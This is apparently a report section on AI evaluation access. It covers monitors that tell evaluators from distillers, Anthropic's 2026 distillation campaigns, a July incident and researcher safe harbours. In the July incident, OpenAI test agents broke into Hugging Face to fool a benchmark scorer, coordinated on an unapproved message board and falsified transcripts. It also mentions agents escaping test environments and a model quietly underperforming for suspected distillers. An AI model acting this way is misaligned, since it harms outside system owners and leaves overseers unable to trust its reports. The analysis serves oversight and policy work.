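Khilar also proves a general limit. For example, suppose evaluators run a benchmark in one week out of five, and their traffic looks exactly like a distiller's. If the developer accepts false alarms in at most 1 per cent of weeks without a hostile campaign, the monitor can flag the evaluators in at most 5 per cent of the weeks when they are working, because 5 per cent of 20 per cent is 1 per cent. Since the distiller's traffic is identical, the monitor will also catch him in at most 5 per cent of the weeks when he is active.

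In general, if the evaluators are active in a share π of weeks and the developer accepts false alarms in a share α of them, it can catch the distiller in at most α/π of weeks. No algorithm that sees only the queries can beat this limit. To catch the distiller more often, the developer can accept more false alarms, or it can find out which accounts belong to the evaluators and exclude them, which brings back the problem of checking who they are.

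Real evaluators and distillers will seldom have exactly the same traffic. Khilar shows that a monitor can accumulate evidence from even a small lasting difference over many weeks. That could work against a campaign lasting months, but sending the 500 prompts might take an afternoon.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic disclosed large distillation campaigns against Claude in February and September 2026. In February it said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. The table combines the February campaigns with the five for which Anthropic gave totals in September.

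| Campaign | Exchanges | Conduct that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Technical details of requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |
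| Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | The same fixed prompt in every request |
| Moonshot, May to July | Over 23 million | Its own customers' requests, secretly passed to Claude |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Requests from selected customers, secretly passed to Claude |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Rotation through hundreds of accounts |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Its customers' past sessions, sent again to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts |

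Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The total number of exchanges had grown considerably since June. At that time, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*, Anthropic put the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts. The account figures are harder to reconcile because the September report mentions a pool of nearly 5,000 and a second pool that took over after a ban. Anthropic may have counted accounts differently the second time.

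The number of requests per account would have helped to expose Alibaba but not Moonshot. If 3,500 accounts had shared Alibaba's 151 million exchanges evenly over three months, each would have sent about 470 a day. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. The requests also looked ordinary, because its customers had written them. Khilar considers this kind of campaign the hardest to detect from queries, and says a monitor that sees only queries may be unable to detect it.

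Anthropic identified the organisations behind the February campaigns mainly from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and shared infrastructure, with some help from other companies that had seen the same people. These signals are good for linking 1,000 accounts to one organisation, but they don't show whether it is testing the model or copying it. In these cases the organisations' identities made the purpose clear, because a rival developer that uses thousands of false accounts has an obvious interest in copying.

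Some of the hostile work looked much like evaluation. Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges, and used Claude mainly to grade another American model's answers. A team that measures models' hacking skills might do the same. In another case, a developer that Anthropic doesn't name sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Until that campaign began, someone who saw only the requests could have taken them for a thorough test of a safeguard.

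Anthropic attributes the September campaigns with "high confidence", but outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports American export controls on the advanced chips they need. None of this makes its accounts false, and the technical details are specific enough for those companies to dispute. But Anthropic's report is the main source for the scale of the campaigns and the signals that exposed them.

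### How a large benchmark run would differ

The number of requests distinguishes a benchmark run from Alibaba's campaign, but not from the smaller campaigns. An evaluator who asks three models the same 1,000 questions, 50 times each because answers vary, will send 150,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

The monitor caught distillation campaigns that used human-written mathematics questions more often (94 per cent of weeks) than campaigns that used machine-written ones (79 per cent). This contradicted an idea on which Khilar had partly based one version of the monitor, that distillers' machine-written questions would be relevant but varied. Distillers might be expected to avoid repeating questions because new answers are more useful for training than slightly different versions of old ones.

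A developer can recognise a public benchmark by comparing requests with the published questions. This doesn't work for the many evaluators who keep their questions private so that developers can't train models on them. A distiller can also easily pass as an evaluator by sending published questions.

The start of a run is ambiguous evidence of who is behind it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Evaluators also hurry to test new models, because their results are most useful while people are deciding whether to rely on them. The end of a run is more informative, because a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, while a distiller can always use more data. But the developer has to let the run finish to see this.

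Evaluators and hostile actors may also react differently to being blocked. After Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. One might expect an evaluator to complain instead, although some researchers have also opened new accounts after a suspension. Khilar suggests testing the reaction by slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves elsewhere. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82 to 98 per cent of innocent teams whose software automatically switched accounts. The full test took 12 weeks.

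An evaluator can best distinguish her run by using one account in her own name and telling the developer in advance how many requests she will send. A distiller with thousands of false accounts can't easily do the same, because a single account with a declared limit would give him too few responses. But someone who wants only a list of 20 gaps could easily copy her approach.

### A monitor for a million accounts

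In an invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile and 100 belong to evaluators. Its monitor flags 99 per cent of the hostile accounts, 90 per cent of the evaluators' accounts and 0.1 per cent of the rest.

The monitor flags 990 hostile accounts, 90 evaluators and about 999 ordinary users. It separates hostile accounts from ordinary ones very well. There is one hostile account for every 999 ordinary ones overall, but the numbers are nearly equal among flagged accounts. It hardly separates hostile accounts from evaluators, though. Hostile accounts outnumber evaluators 10 to 1 overall and 11 to 1 among flagged accounts.

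The odds change so little because a flag multiplies them by the ratio of the two flagging rates, and 99 per cent divided by 90 per cent is only 1.1. Even a monitor that flagged every hostile account would raise the odds only to 11.1:1 if it still flagged 90 per cent of evaluators. To do better, the developer needs evidence that is common among hostile actors and rare among evaluators.

Suppose this evidence is a concealed origin, meaning the user has hidden where the requests come from. The developer finds it in 60 per cent of the flagged hostile accounts and 2 per cent of the flagged evaluators. That leaves 594 hostile accounts and, on average, 1.8 evaluators, so the odds that such an account is hostile rise to 330:1. If the developer bans only these accounts, it will stop more than half of all hostile accounts and lose about two evaluators.

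The other 396 flagged hostile accounts did not conceal their origin, and neither did about 88 of the evaluators. Hostile accounts outnumber evaluators in this group by only 4.5 to 1. A developer that bans the whole group will lose nearly all its evaluators, but if it bans none of them, 396 hostile accounts will stay open. The flagged accounts also include ordinary users, some of whom will have hidden their location for their own reasons.

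Real monitors may be worse than the one in the example. Anthropic announced new defences against distillation on 12 October 2026. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the company's claimed false positive rate as below 0.1 per cent. That is close to the example's invented figure for ordinary users, but the report doesn't specify whether the rate applies to requests or accounts. It also gives no separate rate for evaluators, nearly all of whom could be wrongly flagged without raising the overall rate much. In the example, flagging all 100 evaluators instead of none would add only 0.01 percentage points to the false positive rate across all non-hostile accounts. The example's 99 per cent detection rate is also generous, since hostile accounts are only 0.1 per cent of the total and Khilar's monitors were already unreliable at 2.5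 per cent.

### What happens after a flag

A monitor with these error rates could still be useful if a developer questioned flagged users instead of banning them. The developer in the example has about 2,080 flagged accounts, few enough for staff to contact each one. Similarly, when Anthropic finds signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it requires the user to verify their identity and bans those who don't. When contacted, an evaluator could explain her work, and the developer could check her credentials. The check would take some of her time, but she would keep her account.

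A hidden response is much worse for evaluators than an open refusal, which at least lets them know that their results are incomplete. According to Techzine, Claude Fable 5 may react to an apparent distillation attempt by concealing how it reached an answer and deliberately being less helpful, without an open refusal or a ban. This makes sense against distillers, who would otherwise learn what had given them away. But if the monitor mistakes an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator will measure a weaker model than the one other people use. She might then report that the model lacks a dangerous ability that it has.

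Developers can also make stolen transcripts less useful for training without first identifying the distiller. Claude, for example, summarises its internal reasoning before responding. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Such measures avoid misidentifying people, but they also limit evaluators who need to study the model's reasoning.

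### When honest testers hide

The 2 per cent figure for concealment among evaluators is the least reliable number in the example. An evaluator may hide her identity to test the product as ordinary customers receive it, since a developer that recognised her could treat her account differently. She may also fear losing an account she needs for other work, or use a privacy service out of habit.

If 20 per cent of the flagged evaluators conceal their origin, the developer finds 18 of them alongside the 594 hostile accounts, and the odds fall from 330:1 to 33:1. If 60 per cent do, it finds 54, and the odds return to 11:1. Concealment is then equally common in both groups, so it no longer helps the developer tell them apart. Banning flagged accounts with a concealed origin still stops 594 hostile accounts, but it now excludes 54 evaluators instead of two.

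A developer can make concealment weaker evidence of hostile intent by banning evaluators who use their real names. Each such ban gives other evaluators more reason to hide their identities, which makes the next ban based on concealment more likely to hit one of them. Hostile actors have no reason to become more open, especially if they live where the developer doesn't offer its service. Concealment can remain useful evidence only if evaluators have little to fear from being recognised.

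Other signals are more reliable. Use of a stolen payment card, for example, is good evidence of dishonesty because an evaluator has no legitimate reason to use one, even to protect her privacy. But this signal misses hostile actors who can pay for access themselves, such as states and well-funded companies.

### The privacy cost of keeping a history

A monitor that judges requests one at a time can delete them immediately, but one that judges histories has to keep a record. How much it has to keep depends on the signal it uses. Payment details and the times of requests can link accounts without revealing what anyone wrote. A developer could have detected Alibaba's fixed prompt by storing a short code computed from repeated text. Khilar's monitor uses embeddings, which are harder to read than the original text but still reveal the subjects a person asked about. The monitor that Brown and colleagues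 designed has to keep the full text of suspicious conversations so that a language model can read them together.

Investigators probably need the most intrusive kind of record to tell an evaluator from a hostile actor. Metadata may show that ten accounts belong to the same team, but investigators would have to read the conversations to find a test plan or a draft report. Data retention can therefore help evaluators by preserving evidence that could clear them, but it may also expose flaws they have not yet reported, or private test questions that would be less useful if the developer trained a model on them.

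The distillation cases show that a record can expose many other people. Chinese developers secretly sent their customers' conversations to Claude, so Anthropic received names, email addresses and company data from people who had never chosen to use its service. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies, believing that he was using Moonshot's model. Moonshot caused that exposure by forwarding the conversation, but Anthropic's investigators could describe it only because they had seen the data.

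Retained data can serve purposes other than stopping misuse. Anthropic wrote of its biology cases that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value, and that early insight into such work could support policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. An honest evaluator from a foreign government's institute might reasonably hesitate to test a model under those conditions, because she could have secrets that she isn't entitled to share with an American company.

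Some customers avoid the problem by using zero-data-retention services, under which the developer doesn't keep their requests and answers. Hospitals, banks and law firms may have good reasons to want this, but it also limits what the developer can monitor. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that the reseller platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide its content. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that after Anthropic banned the accounts, the same people repeatedly tried to reach Claude again through zero-retention services.

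Some safeguards still work under zero retention. A classifier can block a request as it arrives, and the developer can see who pays and how much they use the service. The developer could also count blocked requests without keeping their text. But it can't later read a project as a whole, which is how it would find a harmful plan made of harmless-looking parts.

A developer can reasonably require data retention for the riskiest capabilities, as Anthropic proposes in biology, because an undetected harmful project could do great damage and few customers need those capabilities. The requirement is harder to justify for every user of an ordinary chat product, since most will never ask anything dangerous. A developer could offer zero retention for ordinary use and keep records only for users who want relaxed safeguards. Those records would have a fixed deletion date, and the developer would agree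 not to train on evaluators' questions. An evaluator who couldn't accept those terms would need another way to show that her work was honest, or a setting where neither side had to reveal its secrets.

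## Authorised tests that reached outside systems

A developer that monitors an account can read the prompts, but the owner of a system under attack has only the traces the intruder leaves. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and its staff had to work from such traces. The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had a legitimate purpose and nobody would have questioned its credentials, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any test.

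### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a weekend intrusion into part of the company's production systems. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and moved through several clusters (groups of linked servers). Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

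The company could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents because it had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The agents' software also appeared to be based on a security research tool, which was only weak evidence of a test because criminals use such tools too. Hugging Face suggested two possible sources, both incorrect: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model without restrictions.

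When Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The agents, by contrast, had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber.

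On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary quoted by the security specialist Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using, or a related benchmark, CyberGym.

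The agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI's technical report adds that they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services and internal messaging. The agents accessed accounts on other services too, and based the attack in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online.

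### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own test

The table, based on Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's technical report, shows how long the two companies investigated separately.

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break in and spread | Runs the test without knowing of the attack |
| 16 | Discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | |
| 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
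| 19 | | Receives an alert about its internal systems, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents used for storage |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face also told OpenAI on 20 July that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The server's name alone would have been weak evidence against OpenAI, because an intruder can work through an innocent company's machines, as these agents did with the application on Modal. The matching credentials and storage account made the link to OpenAI much more convincing.

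OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of its teams noticed unapproved messages and internet access by an agent in late May, before the break-in. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but a company that improves its monitoring after studying an incident should expect to catch that incident, so this is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one.

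### What the agents were after

In its first public statement about its role, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. Hugging Face drew the same conclusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work.

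An agent taking ExploitGym has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents found another way to work out the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. About 1,200 agents exchanged ideas on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, breaking into the company for help in fooling the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how the flags had been obtained.

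Wijk and colleagues had good evidence for this, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But they relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and they say those systems were often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. In its August account, OpenAI agrees that the supposed check drove much of the behaviour, but still calls the search for solutions a primary cause. The agents probably had both aims.

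On either account, the agents were not trying to make money or do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But this would have been hard to establish during the attack, since agents looking for clues about a scorer may take the same passwords and source code as a spy. The narrow aim also did not restrain the agents. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then returned to its goal of finding a solution.

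### Authorisation by the developer and consent of the owner

When a bank hires a penetration tester, its letter authorises the work and gives the bank's consent as the system's owner. In a test of an AI agent, authorisation and consent are separate. The developer can authorise the test of its model, but only Hugging Face can consent to an attack on its systems. OpenAI already applies this principle to members of its cybersecurity programme.

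OpenAI had not authorised the break-in either. It had approved a test in an environment without direct internet access, and its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, describes the agents as "acting offensively without authorization". Even if an OpenAI manager had approved the attack in writing, Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion without consenting to it. The developer's approval helps settle who is responsible, but it gives the victim no reason to tolerate the attack.

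Consent also depends on what the agent does. Someone who publishes a dataset on Hugging Face agrees to let other people download it, so an agent may normally download it during a test. The application on Modal did not require a login, and some of the passwords and keys that the agents used were already public, but their owners had not agreed to let strangers take over a server or use their accounts.

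An owner who forgives an attack afterwards has not consented to it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He can speak for his company, but not for the owners of the five datasets or of the accounts on other services.

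Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. Proving that OpenAI intended the access would be difficult. But it would be strange to call the episode good-faith research on Hugging Face's security, since OpenAI had not planned to study Hugging Face and nobody had designed the intrusion to avoid harm. Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right, which shows how heavily people rely on the attacker's identity when they interpret an attack.

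A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, relies too much on whether an incident happened during a test. It would require developers to report certain serious incidents, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, yet the exemption might cover that attack because it began in structured testing. An exemption makes sense for a simulated attack that stays inside the developer's systems, but it should no longer apply once an agent enters someone else's systems.

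### Other tests that went wrong

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one model, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured tests. The incidents drew attention to the role of Irregular, an outside testing firm.

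When a separate firm runs a test for a developer, a victim who traces the traffic may find the firm and not the developer. The firm and the developer may then need each other's records to explain what happened, so their contract should settle who monitors the test, who can stop it and who answers the victim. Misconfiguration is a different problem from deliberate escape, because an agent may follow its instructions correctly and still attack a real company if the people who set up the test left a route to the internet open.

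The UK's AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent). An unsanctioned action need not harm an outsider, and the rate could be very different in other tests. But if each run independently had an 8 per cent chance of producing such an action, a test with 50 runs would have about a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Developers that test on this scale should expect some agents to exceed their instructions, and prepare for the possibility that one will reach an outsider's systems.

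METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gives further reason to prepare. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents had escaped their test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

### Advance notice and marked traffic

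Advance notice works well when the tester has chosen the target, because the owner can consent, agree on a time and tell its security staff whom to call. OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face, so it had no planned attack to announce, but it could still have warned the companies its agents were likely to approach. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had requested files from Hugging Face datasets in late May. With little effort, OpenAI could have told Hugging Face that hacking tests would start on 8 July and given it a number to call. That notice would not have amounted to consent, but it might have led Hugging Face to call OpenAI several days earlier.

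A tester could also mark all the traffic that leaves its test environment. The obvious objection is that attackers could copy the mark. If it is only a public label such as "AI safety test", the objection succeeds, because the label costs no more to fake than a false statement of purpose. A mark that the recipient can check with its issuer would be much harder to fake. It could work like this:

1. Before a message leaves, the tester's equipment uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, its destination and the time.
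2. The recipient finds the issuer in a trusted public list and sends it the code and the message. It doesn't rely on contact details in the message itself, which an attacker could invent.
3. The issuer confirms the mark only if the code matches that message, destination and time.

An attacker who copied the code into an attack on another company would fail the check, because the destination would be different. Resending an old message would fail if the issuer accepted each code only once. An attacker who stole the key could still make valid marks, so the tester would have to keep it where neither outsiders nor the agents could reach it. This is a realistic concern, because the agents in OpenAI's test stole another signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials.

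Marks would probably have helped Hugging Face little. The agents attacked it through the application on Modal, so a mark attached when traffic left OpenAI might not have stayed attached from Modal to Hugging Face. Marks are better suited to misconfigured tests, in which an agent reaches the internet directly through the tester's network. The absence of a mark would not prove that traffic was hostile in either case.

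Victims should block the traffic even if it carries a valid mark. The mark shows where the traffic came from, not that the system's owner consented or that the agent will do no harm. Hugging Face would have needed to remove the agents and replace its credentials even if it was certain that OpenAI had sent them. If defenders follow this rule, attackers also have less reason to copy marks, because doing so won't get them more lenient treatment. A mark does help the victim, because it identifies someone who can stop the test and explain what the agents took.

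### Contact points and the tester's records

A victim without a mark to check could ask developers directly whether an attack came from one of their tests. For this to work, developers would have to publish a contact point and staff it at all hours, since agents can run at any time. The staff would also need authority to halt a test while they investigated.

A contact point alone would not have been enough. If Hugging Face had called on 14 July, OpenAI might honestly have said that it knew of no such attack, because its own alert came five days later. To give a useful answer, it would have had to search its records for the server name and storage account that Hugging Face had found. A victim might hesitate to send such details, especially stolen passwords, to a company that could be the attacker. The two could start by comparing server names and times, or codes computed from the passwords,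 which would reveal less.

The search also depends on what the tester has recorded. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside system they had used as a base, but another victim might find nothing comparable. The tester should keep a complete record of outgoing connections, commands and stolen material in a place the agents can't alter. The agents' own account of their actions isn't sufficient, as the falsified transcripts show. Wijk and colleagues warn that their datasets missed a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

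A developer has an interest in making its failure look small, so victims shouldn't have to rely entirely on its reading of these records. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could help with this. The victim should also receive the records about its own systems as soon as the tester finds them, because it may still be using passwords that the agents copied.

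## Safe harbours for researchers who follow published rules

Under a safe harbour, the developer publishes rules of conduct and anyone may test within them. If there is a dispute, somebody compares the tester's actions with the rules. Verification programmes and vouching instead depend on somebody deciding whether an applicant is trustworthy before testing starts. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts.

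This suits the case of the 500 prompts fairly well, because someone applying a rule afterwards can consider what the tester did with the list of 20 gaps.

### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues proposed both kinds of safe harbour in the March 2024 paper in which they also suggested letting universities approve researchers. They built on an earlier proposal by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University to protect people who study social media platforms.

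Under the legal promise, the developer would not take legal action over research that follows its rules. It would treat that research as authorised under US hacking law and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

Under the technical promise, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would not restrict research for being against the company's interests, and it would have research proposals reviewed independently and promptly. A researcher who lost her account could appeal, and would get it back if she had followed the rules.

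In return, researchers would accept duties that already apply in computer security:

- Scope: they test only the systems that the rules cover.
- Disclosure: they report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- Harm: they don't disrupt systems, destroy data or make the product worse for other users.
- Privacy: they don't deliberately access other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

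The protection would cover any flaw in the model, including a tendency to give answers that the developer's usage policy forbids. Older safe harbours protect someone who finds a way into another user's account, but not an evaluator who gets a model to explain how to make a toxin, because that evaluator has not broken into anything.

The duties also come from computer security. They require a researcher to delete a stranger's personal data but don't mention working instructions for a weapon, which could do far more damage if she lost her laptop. A developer that adopted the duties for dangerous biology would need to add limits on how much information she may collect and rules for how she must store it.

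### Who judges good faith

In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call removing that clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. With the clause, a company could sue over findings that embarrassed it and honour the safe harbour in other cases, so the protection would be least reliable for the researchers who most needed it.

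It is harder to say who should judge instead. Longpre and colleagues would prefer that an impartial reviewer handle account suspensions, with published criteria and a deadline of, for example, 30 days. A researcher who is sued would have to justify her conduct in court, which is neutral but expensive for a doctoral student, so she might settle a case that she would have won.

The technical safe harbour also depends partly on who the researcher is, although it is meant to judge conduct. In the sample procedure, a developer may suspend any flagged account that has no registered research plan. If there is a plan, the developer still considers whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution. A careful researcher with no institution could therefore follow every published rule and still lose her account.

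The proposal's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes distinguishing research from malice as "the challenge" in a technical safe harbour, but as tractable with help from independent third parties. The safe harbour therefore avoids the problem of deciding whom to trust only where the developer can decide later, as with a lawsuit. With account access, the developer has to decide immediately whether to leave the account open.

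### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues also surveyed seven developers' policies. The table gives the parts of the survey most relevant to a researcher who fears a lawsuit or a ban.

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explained its enforcement decisions | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some research on model safety | No | Yes |
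| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, without an explicit legal promise | No | No |

OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour in late January, after seeing a draft of the researchers' proposal, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

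The survey reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending researchers most often. It omits most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge how many of the suspensions were mistakes.

They did give details of one case, the artist who found the plagiarism problem in Midjourney's system. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. Its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses also made it difficult to open a new account. Midjourney changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such research. In its terms, it told users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

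Midjourney was one of the three companies with an appeals process, so having one evidently isn't enough. The case also shows how a suspension can make an honest tester look worse. If she opens a second account with another card to finish her research, she has evaded a ban, as a distiller would.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of safety problems that don't count as security flaws. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak information, if they work at least half the time. It also covers ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, which researchers have to apply to join. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and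 it can take specific steps to fix them.

The evaluator who has 20 gaps in a biology classifier to report would probably have to wait for a private campaign or hope for an exception. A bounty also rewards only reports the company wants, whereas a safe harbour protects the researcher even when the company would have preferred not to know. In its announcement, OpenAI promises rewards but doesn't mention lawsuits or suspensions.

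Anthropic's disclosure policy sets conditions for good faith. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, a tester's "sole purpose" must be to find a reportable vulnerability, and she may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. The "minimally required" limit works for a flaw in a login page, which one successful attempt can prove, but it works badly for a classifier. One gap shows only that the classifier is imperfect, which was already known, and she would have to send hundreds of dangerous requests to learn that it misses, say, 4 per cent of them.

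The policy also tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability, or even its existence, without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit the next day. But a rule like this needs a deadline, such as the 90 days in the 2024 proposal, or a company could delay publication indefinitely.

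### Hacking law and copyright law

Researchers want these promises in writing because of two American laws. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A developer might argue that bypassing a safeguard violates the Act, though Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models. Such a claim depends heavily on the lack of authorisation, so a developer that declares research authorised in advance gives up most of it. GitHub already does this for its bug bounty, and its wording also protects researchers who break the rules by accident.

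The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research restrains prosecutors but doesn't stop companies from suing. It also may not cover much AI research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, someone who tests whether a model gives worse advice to women is studying a flaw that hardly counts as a security flaw.

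A company's promise of safe harbour can't bind a prosecutor. Generating some kinds of image is a crime in certain jurisdictions, whatever the reason, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments may have to pass laws to protect the testing of systems that can generate them.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Security researchers have won one, and AI researchers unsuccessfully sought another in the round that ended in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that they wanted it for "trustworthiness" research, including work on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs.

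Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption. She accepted that the subject was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, she concluded that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which also advises on exemptions, disagreed. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records.

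Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that refusing the exemption was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

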